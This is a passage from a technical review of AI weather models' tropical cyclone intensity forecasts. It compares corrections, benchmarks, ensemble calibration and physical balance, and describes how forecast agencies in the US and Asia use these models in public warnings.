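| FuXi | 41.8 | −33.2 |
| ERA5 | 38.1 | −29.9 |
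| ECMWF's physics-based model | about 29 | about −18 |
| 3DTCR | about 27 | about −13 |
| WRF simulations at 3 km | 21.8 | −9.2 |

3DTCR removed well over half of FuXi's bias and did somewhat better than ECMWF's global model, which is a weak baseline for intensity. Its storms were still clearly too weak, partly because the simulations it was trained on were too weak. Those simulations started from ERA5 and followed the observed tracks, so they were not real forecasts. If 3DTCR copied them perfectly, its error would be about the same as theirs.

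In case studies, the rebuilt storms had a calmer eye, a sharper ring of strong winds and a realistic inflow near the surface. For a five-day forecast, 3DTCR takes about three minutes on one graphics processor, while WRF takes about 12 hours on 32 processor cores for a window of the same size. But the rebuilt core does not feed back into FuXi, so making the storm more realistic at one step cannot affect how it develops afterwards.

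In *FuXi-TC*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran WRF on FuXi's quarter-degree grid with FuXi's forecasts as input, then trained a generative model to reproduce the results. On 21 typhoons from 2024, the generative model's wind errors were much smaller than FuXi's and similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model. The WRF simulations did better than ECMWF's model, even though ECMWF's grid is much finer. This is further evidence that a coarse grid is only part of the reason storms are too weak in ERA5 and the models trained on it.

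Typhoon Bebinca made landfall in Shanghai in September 2024 with winds of 42 m/s (82 kt). About half a day before landfall, its highest wind in ERA5 was below 24 m/s (47 kt), and FuXi's five-day forecast for that time was similarly weak. FuXi-TC kept the storm in the same place but raised its winds to about the same strength as in WRF.

The two systems' results are not directly comparable because Guo and colleagues used Chinese two-minute winds, while Liu and colleagues used American one-minute winds. Neither system's results can be compared with AIFS-TC's 10.8 kt, because they are root mean square errors and the AIFS-TC figure is a mean absolute error.

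*VQLTI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines forecasts from the AI model FengWu with an estimate of the greatest intensity that the storm's surroundings could support. Its wind errors were 36 to 43% smaller than those of ECMWF's model for forecasts one to five days ahead.

### The same scoring for different methods

*TCBench* scores many models in the same way on the storms of 2023, which makes them easier to compare. Gomez and colleagues found that WeatherNext Cyclones largely beat the other models on intensity. Their corrected versions of Pangu-Weather matched or beat far more sophisticated models, and the American physics-based ensemble was also among the best.

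The differences were most striking for rapid intensification. In the table, a probabilistic forecast counts as a warning if it gives at least a 30% chance of rapid intensification, and a single forecast counts if it shows the required rise in wind speed. The critical success index was calculated from the published detection and false-alarm rates.

| Model, all basins, 2023 | Episodes detected | Warnings that were false | Critical success index |
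|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather with small neural network | 69% | 46% | 0.43 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 49% | 43% | 0.36 |
| Pangu-Weather with linear regression | 85% | 68% | 0.31 |
| Pangu-Weather with U-Net | 74% | 72% | 0.25 |
| GenCast | 6% | 64% | 0.06 |
| American physics-based ensemble | 0.3% | 60% | below 0.01 |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 0.1% | 92% | below 0.01 |
| AIFS, uncorrected | 0% | 100% | 0 |
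| Pangu-Weather, uncorrected | 0% | no warnings | 0 |

Pangu-Weather went from missing every episode to detecting most of them, without any change to the weather model itself. Its lead over WeatherNext Cyclones is much less certain. The corrected versions started from ERA5 instead of a real-time analysis and were scored on about half as many cases. Their input data also left out times when the storm had already died out, and Gomez and colleagues expect this hid some false alarms. Some of the 24-hour periods at short lead times also began before the forecast did, so part of the rise in wind was already known.

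In a separate comparison for the North Atlantic, regional hurricane models forecast rapid intensification better than the global ensembles. HMON had the highest critical success index, at 0.15, followed by HWRF at 0.14 and Pangu-Weather corrected by the small neural network at 0.13. WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.04. The corrected Pangu-Weather came first on the Peirce skill score, which is the detection rate minus the rate of false alarms among non-events. These results don't establish which model forecasts rapid intensification best, because they cover few episodes in one basin and one year, and the ranking depends on the score used.

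*TCBench* does not include AIFS-TC, 3DTCR or FuXi-TC. AIFS-TC is ineligible in its present form because its training data include 2023, which the benchmark reserves for testing.

### From prototype to routine forecasts

AIFS-TC uses no direct observations of the ocean or the storm's clouds. Satellite images can show changes in a storm's core that a 31-km grid misses. Allen and colleagues suggest adding these images and ocean heat content, the warmth stored in the upper ocean. ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts the atmosphere together with waves, sea ice and the surface ocean. The prototype could supply some of the missing ocean information, although surface temperature alone doesn't show how deep the warm water goes.

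A correction also depends on the errors of the model it was trained on. Philippé and colleagues showed that AIFS makes much stronger storms when its final training omits the multi-step stage. If ECMWF adopted that change, the current AIFS-TC would add too much wind and need retraining. But keeping the correction separate lets ECMWF train AIFS for the best general forecast and correct the storms afterwards, without losing accuracy elsewhere.

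By July 2026, ECMWF had a prototype that corrected both the single AIFS forecast and the members of its ensemble. For Hurricane Fausto in the eastern Pacific, the corrected forecasts from 20 July closely followed the storm's strengthening, while the uncorrected ones stayed too weak. In August, Maier-Gerber and colleagues listed the next steps as a real-time system, stress tests and trials with specialist forecasters, for example at Météo-France. ECMWF does not appear to have announced a routine service by early December 2026.

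Niu (2026) reports that China's Zhejiang Meteorological Observatory ran a similar system, Baguan-cyclone, throughout the 2025 typhoon season and used it for public warnings and emergency response. Baguan-cyclone corrects both the track and the intensity of AI forecasts.

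## Four ensembles compared on 178 cyclones

A correction like AIFS-TC improves the figures for a storm's wind and pressure but leaves the storm on the forecast map as weak as before. Chalumeau and colleagues, a team mostly from the insurer AXA and the French research institute INRIA, examined the storms on the maps. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with three AI ensembles: DeepMind's GenCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, and FGN, which uses the same method as WeatherNext Cyclones. In 2025, FGN forecast storm positions much better than ECMWF's ensemble, but the peak winds FGN forecast were too weak.

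### Two settings that don't compare

The 178 cyclones come from all basins, and each reached at least 64 kt in the American records. Each model made one 15-day forecast per storm, with 49 or 50 members, starting at least 12 hours before the storm's first recorded wind. Using one forecast per storm makes the cases more independent than those in NHC's tables, where a long-lived storm counts many times. But because the forecasts start so early, the benchmark provides little evidence about forecasts that start from a mature hurricane.

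| | 2021–2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Storms | 125 | 53 |
| AI models | GenCast, FourCastNet 3 | FGN, operational GenCast |
| Training data | ERA5 | ERA5, then ECMWF's operational analyses |
| Reference for wind and pressure | ERA5 | ECMWF's operational analyses |
| Reference for position | Best tracks | Best tracks |

Scores can be compared fairly only within a column. The two columns differ in their storms, model versions and reference data, so a change in score between them doesn't measure progress. For example, ECMWF's analyses have stronger peak winds than ERA5, so the same forecast would look weaker in the 2025 setting. The physics-based baseline also changed. ECMWF ran four versions of its ensemble during the earlier period and reduced the grid spacing from 18 to 9 km in June 2023.

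### Better positions

Most studies score the average position of an ensemble's members, which can mislead when the members split into separate clusters, as ECMWF's did for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025. Chalumeau and colleagues instead turned the members' positions into a map of probability density. Their score is the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's actual position, so lower is better.

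| Period and model | Position score | Storms on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble | Members in which the tracker found the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–23, GenCast | 13.31 | 68% | 74.9% |
| 2021–23, FourCastNet 3 | 13.39 | 58% | 73.5% |
| 2021–23, ECMWF's ensemble | 13.49 | – | 72.4% |
| 2025, FGN | 12.13 | 90% | 78.9% |
| 2025, operational GenCast | 12.55 | 78% | 78.0% |
| 2025, ECMWF's ensemble | 13.06 | – | 66.2% |

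FGN's lead of 0.93 over ECMWF's ensemble means that it typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times (e^0.93) as much probability density. GenCast's lead of 0.18 in the earlier period corresponds to a factor of only 1.2.

The 90% refers to 41 storms, so FGN did better on about 37 of them. If the two ensembles were equally good, FGN would win about 20 or 21, give or take 3, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. However, the position score leaves out 12 of the 53 storms because the tracker found them in too few members of at least one model. It also covers only cyclones that formed, so it doesn't penalize false alarms. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that in *TCBench* the American physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on another probabilistic track score.

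FGN was also best at placing the strong winds around the centre at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then ECMWF's ensemble. To test placement separately from intensity, the researchers compared the windiest tenth of the area in each model's forecasts with the windiest tenth in the analysis. This method does not penalise a model whose winds are uniformly too weak.

### Peak winds that stay too low

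The researchers calculated peak wind by taking each member's highest 10-metre wind in a box around the observed track and averaging across members. In 2025, FGN and GenCast forecast winds that were too weak by similar amounts at short and intermediate lead times, while the bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within ±10%.

Those percentages are relative to an average peak wind of 19.5 m/s (38 kt) in the analyses, so 10% is less than 4 kt. The average is low partly because it covers all 15 days, including times when the storm was still forming or had dissipated. The AI models' bias shrank at long lead times, perhaps only because many storms had weakened by then. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much the AI models underestimate winds at the peak of a major hurricane.

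The reference for these results is ECMWF's own analysis, in which storms are weaker than in reality. ECMWF's good result means that its ensemble roughly keeps the strength of storms in its analyses, while storms in the AI ensembles are weaker still. It isn't evidence that ECMWF forecasts real hurricane winds well. In the 2023 trial, which used best tracks as the reference, storms in ECMWF's model were about 20 kt too weak.

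FGN's winds are still weak, and its earlier training on ERA5 seems a more likely main cause than blurring. Both AI models finished their training on ECMWF's analyses, yet the strengths of their storms were closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the earlier training still affects the models, but they had no version trained without ERA5 to compare. Blurring seems less likely because FGN's global wind and pressure maps contain more fine detail than the analyses, although some of that detail may be artifacts and a global measure is limited evidence about cyclones.

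Better track forecasts would not fix the wind errors. Ensemble members that misplaced a storm also tended to get its wind wrong, but the correlation for the AI models in 2025 was only about 0.4, so track error accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in wind error.

The breakdown by ocean basin covers position and the overall accuracy of the weather near the storm, but not the peak-wind bias. In 2025, ECMWF's ensemble scored worst on both measures in every basin and every hurricane category. FGN scored best in all but two cases. GenCast was slightly ahead on position for Category 3 storms and on nearby weather in the South Pacific. The South Pacific had only three storms, and another basin had only one. The results agree across basins, but there were too few storms to show where FGN's advantage is largest.

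In the earlier period, FourCastNet 3's position forecasts got steadily worse from Category 1 to Category 5. ECMWF's ensemble forecast positions worst for Category 2 storms and improved for stronger ones, so the positions of strong storms weren't simply harder to forecast.

### Spread and the chance of a major hurricane

An ensemble is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. One way to check this is to sort the members' winds at a grid point from lowest to highest and see where the reference value falls. With 49 members there are 50 possible slots, and each should contain the reference value 2% of the time. If the value lands too often in the lowest and highest slots, the members are too alike and the ensemble is overconfident.

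In 2025, FGN and GenCast had too little spread, both at intermediate lead times and for the highest wind at each place over the whole forecast. The analysis was often windier than every ensemble member, and less often calmer than every member. ECMWF's ensemble had too much spread at short and intermediate lead times. All three looked well calibrated at long lead times, but most of the storms had died out by then.

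An overconfident ensemble can badly distort the chance of a major hurricane, which begins at 96 kt. Suppose a storm's wind three days from now really follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80 kt and a standard deviation of 20 kt:

| Ensemble | Mean (kt) | Standard deviation (kt) | Stated chance of a major hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80 | 20 | 21% |
| Too much spread | 80 | 28 | 28% |
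| Too little spread | 80 | 12 | 9% |
| Too little spread and 10 kt too weak | 70 | 12 | 1.5% |

Together, the two faults turn a real one-in-five chance of a major hurricane into a forecast chance of one in 66. Nearly half of all 50-member ensembles drawn from a distribution with both faults would contain no major hurricane.

Too little spread pushes the stated chance towards 0 or 100%, so it can raise the chance as well as lower it. If the mean were 112 kt, the true chance would be 79%, but the narrow ensemble would put it at 91%. Forecasting storms too weak always lowers the stated chance, so both errors lower it for a storm that will probably stay just below major-hurricane strength.

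A common summary is the spread/skill ratio, which Alet and colleagues define as the typical spread of the members divided by the root mean square error of their mean. The ratio should be 1. In the example, the narrow but unbiased ensemble has a ratio of 12/20, or 0.6. Adding the 10-kt bias raises the error to √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 kt and lowers the ratio to 0.54. So a low ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether an ensemble needs more spread, stronger storms or both.

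The benchmark tested calibration against gridded analyses, point by point. Those analyses underestimate cyclone winds, so counting the members with winds above 96 kt on the map will give too low a probability of such winds, even for an ensemble that passes this test. The results don't apply to the separate cyclone output of WeatherNext Cyclones, which the benchmark didn't use.

### Does the wind still follow the pressure?

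FGN's training scores each variable at each place separately, so it doesn't directly reward the right combination of low pressure and strong wind. Chalumeau and colleagues took the highest wind and lowest pressure near the storm from each ensemble member at each time. In 2025, storms in both AI models had weaker winds and higher pressures than in the analyses.

To remove this overall weakness, they replaced each wind and pressure value with its rank among that model's forecasts, starting at 1 for the weakest wind and the lowest pressure. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of ranks, where −1 would mean that the wind rises every time the pressure falls.

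| Dataset | Rank correlation, 2021–23 | Rank correlation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FGN | – | −0.83 |
| GenCast | −0.83 | −0.84 |
| FourCastNet 3 | −0.83 | – |
| ECMWF's ensemble | −0.84 | – |
| Reference data | −0.86 | −0.88 |

The AI models therefore keep most of the relation between pressure and wind, and in the earlier period they did about as well as the physics-based ensemble. This helps explain why corrections work. If a model's storms with lower pressure also have stronger winds, a formula that converts pressure to wind can recover much of the missing strength, as it did when Alet and colleagues applied one to GenCast.

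But a model can easily pass this test with winds that are much too weak. Suppose three storms have pressures of 990, 970 and 950 hPa and winds of 50, 80 and 110 kt. A model that gets the pressures right but predicts winds of 40, 50 and 55 kt still has a perfect rank correlation of −1 between pressure and wind, although its strongest storm has half the wind it should. Rank correlation measures only whether the wind increases as the pressure falls.

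### The Rice study of physical balance

A stricter test is whether storms satisfy gradient-wind balance, in which the inward pressure force matches the outward effects of the circling wind. Weng and Gori, at Rice University, applied this test to storms from Pangu-Weather and Aurora in the North Atlantic and western Pacific between 2020 and 2025. The AI storms satisfied the balance less often than those in ERA5. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that the study covered roughly 200 storms and that departures from balance were largest near the centre, where the damaging winds are.

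A storm can pass the rank test and fail this one because, near the centre, the pressure-gradient force needed to balance the wind grows almost with the square of the wind speed. At 20° latitude and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 m/s (97 kt) balances an inward acceleration of about 0.053 m/s², while a wind of 30 m/s (58 kt) balances only 0.020 m/s². A model that weakens the wind by 40% must weaken the pressure gradient by 63% to stay in balance. If it weakens both by 40%, its strong storms will still have the lowest pressures and the strongest winds, but their pressure gradients will be too strong for their winds.

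Weng and Gori also found that both models overestimated the radius of maximum wind (the distance from a storm's centre to its ring of strongest wind), especially in extreme storms. The storms' outer size and forward speed were about right. Aurora's intensities were closer to ERA5's than Pangu-Weather's were.

Some departure from balance is normal. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* examined a regional AI model for such departures, and the 2026 study notes that exact balance describes a steady storm, whose intensity isn't changing. Physics-based forecasts and analyses don't have to satisfy it exactly. A network that always produced perfectly balanced storms would be wrong about those that are rapidly strengthening. The Rice comparison uses ERA5's departures from balance as its standard, which makes it more informative than a pass-or-fail test.

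Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the same approach further in *ExtremePhysBench*. For 125 cyclones that made landfall, they measured how closely six AI models and the American GFS matched ERA5 on several features of the wind, rotation and warm core. Aurora was best on the circulation within 150 km of the centre and GraphCast on the warm core. For one storm, Meari, two forecasts had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 ordinary measures but differed by 9.5 points out of 100 on physical structure. However, because the score measures resemblance to ERA5, a forecast with a stronger and more realistic core than ERA5's could lose points.

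The evidence against the older models is fairly consistent. Sun and colleagues found the same lack of balance in FourCastNet, whether or not its training data included strong storms. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) reports that Pangu-Weather's winds and pressure patterns outside the tropics became less consistent with each other as the forecast went on. But all these models make a single forecast. Chalumeau and colleagues tested the newer ensembles only for the looser relation between peak wind and lowest pressure, so it is unclear whether FGN's storms are in balance.

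### Why WeatherNext Cyclones scored so much better

WeatherNext Cyclones uses the same method as FGN and nearly matched NHC's official intensity forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025. That result doesn't necessarily contradict FGN's weak winds here, because the two sets of scores measure different things.

| | FGN in the benchmark | WeatherNext Cyclones in NHC's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wind | Highest value on the weather map | Separate cyclone output |
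| Reference | ECMWF's analyses | Best tracks |
| Shifted to the observed intensity | No | Yes |
| Forecasts per storm | One, from around its formation | One every six hours |

A forecast's intensity score depends most on whether the wind speeds come from the cyclone output or the weather maps. In the developers' own tests, the cyclone output was much more accurate on intensity than the weather maps from the same forecasts.

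The networks also differ slightly. The benchmark used archived forecasts from WeatherNext 2, which Google DeepMind's announcement (reposted by PreventionWeb) describes as a later update similar to WeatherNext Cyclones. The difference probably matters little for the comparison, since Alet and colleagues found that training on storm records hardly changed the weather maps.

### Using the maps in surge and damage models

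The cyclone output is enough for someone who wants to know how strong a hurricane will be, but a storm-surge or damage model needs the wind at every point along the coast. Balaji (2026) notes that the impact at landfall depends strongly on the structure and extent of the wind field, which official advisories generally don't describe fully. The AI model's weather map is the obvious source for this information, but its winds are too weak.

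An error in wind speed grows in a surge model because the wind's force on the water rises roughly with the square of its speed. If the map shows 60 kt where the real wind is 100 kt, the modeled force is about 36% of the true force. If wind damage rises with the cube of the speed, the estimated damage is about 22% of the true figure. A central pressure that is too high also lowers the modeled surge, by roughly 1 cm for each hPa.

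Multiplying every wind speed by 100/60 would correct the peak, but it would also strengthen the outer winds, which may have been about right. The pressure gradient near the centre would have to be about 2.8 times as steep to match the new winds. If the ring of strongest wind was already too wide, as in the storms that Weng and Gori examined, the corrected storm would have its strongest winds hit too long a stretch of coast.

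A better option is to rebuild the storm from the cyclone output. A user can fit an idealised vortex to a member's forecast of the storm's intensity, radius of maximum wind and extent of strong winds in each quadrant, then place the vortex in the surrounding weather from the same member. For 2023 and 2024, the model forecast the extent of strong winds more accurately than all four American regional hurricane models at every lead time.

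One weak point, noted by a referee in the *Peer Review File*, is that the quadrant values don't determine a unique wind field, so different fitting methods will give different winds between the known points. Another is the radius of maximum wind, which is important for storm surge and hard to predict even with HAFS. When a second referee asked for results on this radius, Alet and colleagues wrote that their internal tests showed significant improvements, but they published no scores because the storm records contain too few observations of it. Most of the training data also predate 2021, when NHC began to review this radius after each Atlantic season.

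The other option is a system such as 3DTCR, which Liu and colleagues use to rebuild the storm's whole core. This gives a surge model a complete wind map, but the rebuilt storms are still too weak on average.

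## Using AI intensity forecasts in public warnings

People in a cyclone's path mostly act on official forecasts and warnings, not on the output of any one model. A forecaster who knows that a model underestimates storm intensity can adjust for it. How well this works depends on the other information the forecaster can compare the model with, which varies widely between countries.

### How a forecast becomes a warning at NHC

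NHC issues a forecast for each storm every six hours. A specialist compares the early guidance, forecasts the track and maximum wind up to five days ahead, and explains the reasoning in a written discussion. If hurricane-force winds threaten the US coast, NHC issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, and a hurricane warning about 36 hours before. State and local officials decide whether to order evacuations.

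In 2025, NHC forecasters could consult DeepMind's cyclone model and two global AI models, one from ECMWF and one from NOAA. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that NHC and its partners tested the models before using them for operational decisions, and that forecasters began to treat them as guidance during the season as they gained experience. Cangialosi and colleagues note that forecasts from some AI systems did not consistently arrive in time for routine use.

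The next step was to add DeepMind's model to the consensus aids. The *Weekly Report* (2026) of CIRA, a Colorado State University institute that works with NOAA, describes work in April 2026 to rebuild both the simple averages and HCCA around the model. By June, the unweighted intensity average, IVCN, included it.

A corrected consensus such as HCCA can remove a bias that stays the same from storm to storm, but it has to estimate that bias from past forecasts. AI developers update their models within months or even weeks, as Lowry told Meszaros, while physics-based models change once a year at best. For example, HCCA might add 8 kt to a model whose intensity forecasts have been too low. If the developers fix the fault in mid-season, HCCA will keep adding 8 kt, and the model's corrected forecasts will be too high until enough new forecasts have accumulated to update the correction.

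The specialist still makes the final decision. NHC's discussions often cited DeepMind's model during Hurricane Melissa, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), and Hogsett says the AI models settled early on the storm's likely track and intensity. But NHC's official intensity forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than all the guidance up to four days ahead, so the forecasters did more than copy a model. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that DeepMind's model had the best track forecast for Hurricane Isaias in 2026 but did worse on intensity than NHC's blended forecast. Isaias was the first hurricane to strike the US mainland since NHC began using these models, as none struck the United States in 2025.

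Forecasters are also wary because they can't see why an AI model gives the answer it does. Franklin calls such models "something like a black box". If a physics-based model keeps a storm weak, a forecaster can look for the cause, such as strong wind shear in the simulation, and judge whether it is realistic. This is harder with WeatherNext Cyclones, because its intensity forecast comes from a separate output, not from the simulated storm.

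### What a 29-kt error does to a warning

The winds in ECMWF's uncorrected AIFS forecasts were about 29 kt too low on average in 2025. The table shows what would happen if such forecasts were used without correction. It applies the same error to every storm, although the real error is larger for strong storms.

| Actual wind (kt) | Forecast wind (kt) | Actual class | Forecast class |
|---|---|---|---|
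| 60 | 31 | Tropical storm | Tropical depression |
| 90 | 61 | Category 2 | Tropical storm |
| 110 | 81 | Category 3 | Category 1 |
| 140 | 111 | Category 5 | Category 3 |

The 110-kt storm would still get a hurricane warning, because its forecast of 81 kt is well above the 64-kt threshold. The 90-kt storm would not, so the bias is more likely to prevent a hurricane warning for a fairly ordinary hurricane than for a stronger one.

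If an AI model forecast 81 kt for the 110-kt storm, officials might evacuate too few people. Evacuation plans commonly divide the coast into zones according to the surge that storms of different strengths could bring, so officials who expected a Category 1 hurricane might clear only the lowest ground. The force of the wind on the water depends on the square of its speed, so the forecast would imply only (81/110)², or 54%, of the true force. If the real wind would raise the sea by 3 m, a surge model using the forecast wind would show about 1.6 m, and a house 2 m above sea level would seem safe. NHC bases its own surge forecasts on its official forecast, so an AI model's low forecast could affect them only by first misleading the forecaster.

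Adding 29 kt to every AI forecast would make weaker storms look too strong. If evacuating one more zone costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent in a Category 3 hurricane, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of Category 3 winds (at least 96 kt) exceeds 20%. Suppose the best available forecast is unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 15 kt. For one storm, it gives 110 kt and the AI model gives 81 kt. For another, it gives 70 kt and the AI model gives 60 kt.

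| Forecast used | Wind (kt) | Apparent chance of Category 3 or above | Real chance | Clear the zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong storm, raw AI | 81 | 16% | 82% | No |
| Strong storm, 29 kt added | 110 | 82% | 82% | Yes |
| Weaker storm, raw AI | 60 | 1% | 4% | No |
| Weaker storm, 29 kt added | 89 | 32% | 4% | Yes |

Officials using the raw forecast would leave people in the evacuation zone when a major hurricane was very likely. If they used the flat correction, they would evacuate people for a storm with a 96% chance of staying below major-hurricane strength. A correction that depends on the individual forecast, as AIFS-TC's does, should avoid much of this problem.

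Even perfect probabilities produce false alarms. If the threshold for evacuation is 20%, officials would rightly clear the zone at a 25% chance, but the evacuation would prove unnecessary three times out of four. WMO's *Typhoon Committee boosts regional disaster resilience* reports that China evacuated 3.5 million people for typhoons in 2025 and had ten deaths, a result the organisation credits to forecasts, warnings and good disaster management. If a tenth of those evacuations had been unnecessary, 350,000 people would have moved without needing to.

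### Forecasts that jump between runs

An evacuation is hard to reverse, so forecasters also care how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. In September 2026, Hurricane Lowell's track shifted well to the east in the three days before it passed Hawaii, putting Kauaʻi and Niʻihau at risk of a direct hit. Lowry reports that DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors for Lowell than any other model or the official forecast. But its early forecasts changed far more from one to the next than NHC's did.

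The same can happen with intensity. Suppose a hurricane makes landfall at 100 kt. A model's four successive forecasts of its landfall intensity are 115, 90, 110 and 95 kt, and the official ones are 112, 111, 110 and 110 kt. The model's mean error is slightly smaller, at 10 kt against 10.75 kt. But anyone following the model would have seen its forecast change from Category 4 to 2, then to 3, and back to 2, while the official forecast correctly stayed at Category 3.

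NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this kind of steadiness. When a model's forecast shifts, forecasters wait to see whether the next runs confirm the change, so the official forecast is slow to follow when the model is right. This may be part of why DeepMind's tracks have beaten NHC's.

Forecasts from traditional models can also jump sharply between runs. Choy and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Hong Kong Observatory's first operational year with AI models and found that the AI track forecasts changed less between runs than those of the traditional global models it compared them with. This finding covers only one season in one region, and it doesn't show how steady the intensity forecasts were.

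### What agencies in Asia have found

The Typhoon Committee, an intergovernmental body of weather services in Asia and the Pacific, published some of the most detailed intensity figures from outside the United States in *Promoting Technical Exchange of AI Applications in Tropical Cyclone Analysis and Forecasting*. Agencies in China, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea supplied AI forecasts for the 2024 typhoon season, and the South Korean weather service scored them against Japanese best tracks. Of the 19 sets of forecasts, 17 had enough wind data to score, and all 17 made storms too weak. The table gives the average wind error for each AI model.

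| AI model (kt) | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | −18.1 | −21.6 | −23.8 | −24.9 | −24.5 |
| GraphCast | −21.9 | −26.4 | −28.3 | −29.2 | −26.9 |
| FuXi | −22.5 | −25.8 | −27.2 | −26.9 | −25.1 |
| Pangu-Weather | −23.2 | −26.2 | −27.9 | −29.6 | −27.9 |
| FengWu | −23.7 | −27.4 | −30.0 | −33.5 | −34.2 |
| FengQing | −25.2 | −29.3 | −31.6 | −33.2 | −31.1 |
| FourCastNet v2 | −26.6 | −30.8 | −33.6 | −34.7 | −31.4 |

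The Japanese records use ten-minute winds, so the shortfall would be even larger against one-minute winds. On the same storms, the official forecasts and the physics-based global models often had less than half the bias of the best AI models. The comparison did not include WeatherNext Cyclones.

Given errors like these, agencies have mostly adopted AI for track first. In 2025, the Hong Kong Observatory began using AI models alongside physics-based models in its operational track forecasts. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting* (Lai, 2025) reports that the Observatory's forecasters still see an advantage in physics-based models for intensity and wind distribution.

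Lai's example is Super Typhoon Saola in 2023. The European, American and Japanese physics-based models forecast storm- to hurricane-force winds around Hong Kong, while Pangu-Weather forecast only strong to gale-force winds. The Hong Kong Observatory issues signal No. 8 when it expects gales in the city and No. 10, the highest, when it expects hurricane-force winds. It issued No. 10 for Saola. A forecaster who relied on Pangu-Weather alone would have had no reason to issue a signal above No. 8.

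The Observatory feeds the large-scale weather from global AI models into a regional physics-based model with a fine grid to improve intensity forecasts. In case studies, this hybrid captured the rapid intensification of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024 with a small error, and forecasters now consult it in real time. There are too few case studies to show how often it would give a false alarm.

The Observatory is also testing an AI model for rapid intensification on real-time data. The Chinese research institute SIAT developed the model and says that, in its own comparison, the model had more hits and fewer false alarms than NHC's forecasts, according to The Star's *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons* (2026).

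China's National Meteorological Center corrects the AI forecasts statistically, much as AIFS-TC does. A neural network uses the three-dimensional circulation around the storm to adjust the forecast wind. The center reports that this removes the bias and cuts the mean absolute error by 40%. If the raw error were 28 kt, about 17 kt would remain, still enough to put many storms in the wrong category.

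The centre also has a model that uses satellite images to predict rapid intensification over the next 12 hours, with an accuracy above 75%. That figure is hard to interpret because a forecast that never predicted rapid intensification would be right more than 90% of the time on an ordinary sample of storms.

*Utilization of AI by JMA* describes the Japan Meteorological Agency's plan to combine AI models with physics-based ones. The agency's researchers tested this on all western Pacific storms from 2021 to 2024 and found that a consensus of both types forecast tracks more accurately than a consensus of AI models alone. In another test, they refined an AI model's grid around Japan, after which the model could produce very strong typhoons. They do not report the model's average intensity errors, so it is unclear whether it produces these typhoons at the right times.

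India is at an earlier stage. The Ministry of Earth Sciences' *Parliament Question* (2026) lists Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet as sources of experimental forecasts. For cyclone intensity, the Indian service uses a machine-learning version of the Dvorak satellite technique to estimate a storm's current strength.

### Where there is little to check a forecast against

An NHC forecaster who doubts an AI model's intensity forecast can compare it with four regional hurricane models and, for many storms near land, with measurements from aircraft. Few forecasters elsewhere can do the same, because most basins have no routine flights into storms and many small weather services have no regional hurricane model of their own.

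Australia's Bureau of Meteorology and Météo-France's centre on La Réunion, which forecast for large parts of the Southern Hemisphere, do not appear to have published intensity scores for AI models. Such scores would be especially useful there because both WeatherNext Cyclones and AIFS-TC forecast southern storms about 10 kt too weak in 2025. Forecasters could add 10 kt to the models' forecasts, but with only one season of data and no aircraft measurements, they cannot be sure the same error will recur.

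A global physics-based model is not a safe check on storm strength either. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* covers the UK's physics-based global model, which many countries consult. That model also forecast storms that were too weak, and the size of the error differed greatly between basins. The table shows how far the forecast central pressure was above the observed value.

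| Pressure bias, 2025 (hPa) | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | +12.3 | +18.9 | +24.6 | +31.3 | +34.0 |
| Eastern North Pacific | +6.8 | +9.5 | +11.1 | +13.5 | +17.9 |
| Western North Pacific | +8.2 | +11.2 | +11.5 | +11.0 | +6.5 |
| North Indian Ocean | +2.4 | +4.5 | +5.5 | – | – |

The North Indian figures come from very few forecasts, only two of them at 72 hours. In the North Atlantic, the bias was of the same order as that of uncorrected AIFS, which forecast pressures there about 19 hPa too high on average over the first week. It is therefore not very reassuring when both models forecast a weak storm.

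### Dependence on analyses and storm records

AI models cannot yet replace physics-based systems, because they start from those systems' analyses. The Korean service tested how much the starting analysis matters by running three AI models from three different analyses. The table shows the track error followed by the average wind error at 72 hours for the 2024 typhoons.

| AI model | ECMWF analysis | Korean analysis | Unified Model analysis |
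|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 134 km, −27.8 kt | 161 km, −28.0 kt | 173 km, −28.7 kt |
| Pangu-Weather | 135 km, −27.7 kt | 194 km, −28.2 kt | 188 km, −29.0 kt |
| FourCastNet v2 | 205 km, −32.8 kt | 195 km, −33.3 kt | 254 km, −34.6 kt |

The choice of starting analysis changed the track error by up to 59 km but the wind error by less than 2 kt. This agrees with the Guangdong trial of Pangu-Weather and extends the result to two more models. A country that starts an AI model from a poorer analysis will mainly lose track accuracy, which can still ruin a warning for a particular stretch of coast.

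The same model can also score differently at different agencies. Hong Kong and Korea both ran Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's analysis and used the same tracking program, but Hong Kong's 72-hour track error was 114 km and Korea's was 135 km. The Typhoon Committee's experts suspect that the agencies set up the model and prepared the data differently. The samples also differed, because Hong Kong ran the model four times a day and Korea ran it twice.

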